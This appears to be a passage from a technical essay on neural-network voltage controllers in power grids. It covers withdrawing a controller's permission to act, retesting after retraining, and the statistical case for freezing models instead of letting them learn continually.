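Withdrawing a controller can leave the grid insecure even when no line has failed. The two parallel lines carry 120 MW because a controller can relieve one if the other fails. When an alarm withdraws the controller at 18:00, the grid stops being N-1 secure until redispatch has reduced the flow to 100 MW. If the power station needs 45 minutes for this, the region has no protection against an outage during that time. The grid operator therefore needs plans that a conventional program can carry out in the meantime. It also has to pay for redispatch every time it withdraws the controller, which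 gives the people in charge a reason to delay.

Withdrawing the voltage controller's permission to act without approval causes little disruption. The last approved set-points come back into force, energy losses rise by a few per cent, and staff return to their old method. This ease of withdrawal is another reason to begin closed-loop operation with tasks like this one.

### Why repairing one case is not enough

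Suppose the voltage controller chose an unsafe set-point at noon on a Sunday in May, when load was low and a 200 MW solar park suddenly disconnected. Stiasny and colleagues argue that retraining the controller on that Sunday isn't enough, because the test that missed the problem would stay the same. Even if the retrained controller responds correctly to that Sunday, this is weak evidence that it would respond correctly on a Saturday in April when a different park disconnects and a line is out for maintenance.

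So the team has to find the gap in the requirement profile. If the state was within the operating domain, the profile needs a new class of test scenarios, for example the sudden loss of any plant above 50 MW at low load. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100 in that class takes 299 new scenarios without a failure. If the state was outside the domain, the controller should have stopped, and the fault is in the program that monitors the domain, which retraining the controller would not fix.

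Retraining can also make a controller worse in situations it used to handle well. All of a neural network's parameters contribute to all of its actions, so a change that improves its actions on a Sunday in May may worsen them on an evening in January. The retrained model therefore has to pass the entire test again on scenarios that the developers haven't seen, in addition to any renewed legal assessment.

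This is slow, and an engineer who knows exactly what went wrong may find it absurd. In the meantime, the grid operator can withdraw the controller's permission to act in the states that caused trouble, which takes minutes and doesn't change the model. The controller then hands over to staff whenever load is low and solar output is high, until a tested version is ready. This is a good temporary solution, provided that the exclusions don't accumulate until the controller can rarely act.

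### Controllers that keep learning

Continual learning could make much of this unnecessary. The controller would keep adjusting its parameters in operation and adapt to the new solar park by itself. *The Vision of Self-Management* proposes that distribution grids configure, optimise and heal themselves in this way, with people setting goals and normally staying out of individual decisions. The argument has some force because existing products take considerable effort to configure, and no company can send an engineer to retest a controller in each of several hundred thousand local grids. However, this is a concept paper that leaves implementation to future work and acknowledges that adaptive systems need guarantees of reliability under conditions nobody anticipated.

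The trouble is that every piece of evidence so far belongs to one fixed set of parameters. If the controller changes every night, then after a year without failures each version has 24 hours of experience. The upper limit on the failure rate of the version now in charge is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.12$$

per hour, compared with 0.00034 for a frozen model. With two updates a week, the schedule used in the Jiangsu trial, it is about 3.5 per cent. These limits are too pessimistic if successive versions are nearly identical. But then somebody has to show that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in behaviour, and for neural networks this is often false near a threshold, where the controller switches from one action to another.

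Monitoring also gets harder, because a rise in refusals could come from the latest update as well as from the grid, the data or the check. A controller might learn from a broken meter to treat the wrong voltage as normal. Staff can return to the last version that worked only if someone has kept it and knows which one it was.

A grid operator can get much of the benefit of continued learning by keeping a separate copy of the controller that learns from live data but has no influence on the grid. Once a month, the team freezes this copy as a candidate, tests it on new scenarios and runs it in shadow operation beside the version controlling the grid.

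Frequent releases need a stricter test, for the same reason that repeated attempts at the offline test do. If 12 candidates a year share the permitted 5 per cent error, each has to pass 5,478 scenarios without a failure. At Manoharan's 3 seconds per scenario, this takes under five hours. It is harder to supply 5,478 scenarios every month that no earlier candidate has influenced, and to keep the underlying grid model up to date.

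That effort may be out of proportion for a small local grid, where the operator could instead let the controller learn freely within limits it can't change. Approval would then depend almost entirely on the runtime check and the maximum set-point change, and the operator would have to assume that the controller will eventually take the worst action these limits allow. That is acceptable if the worst action puts the voltage in one street a few volts too high, but not on a transmission grid, where a learned controller should stay frozen between releases.
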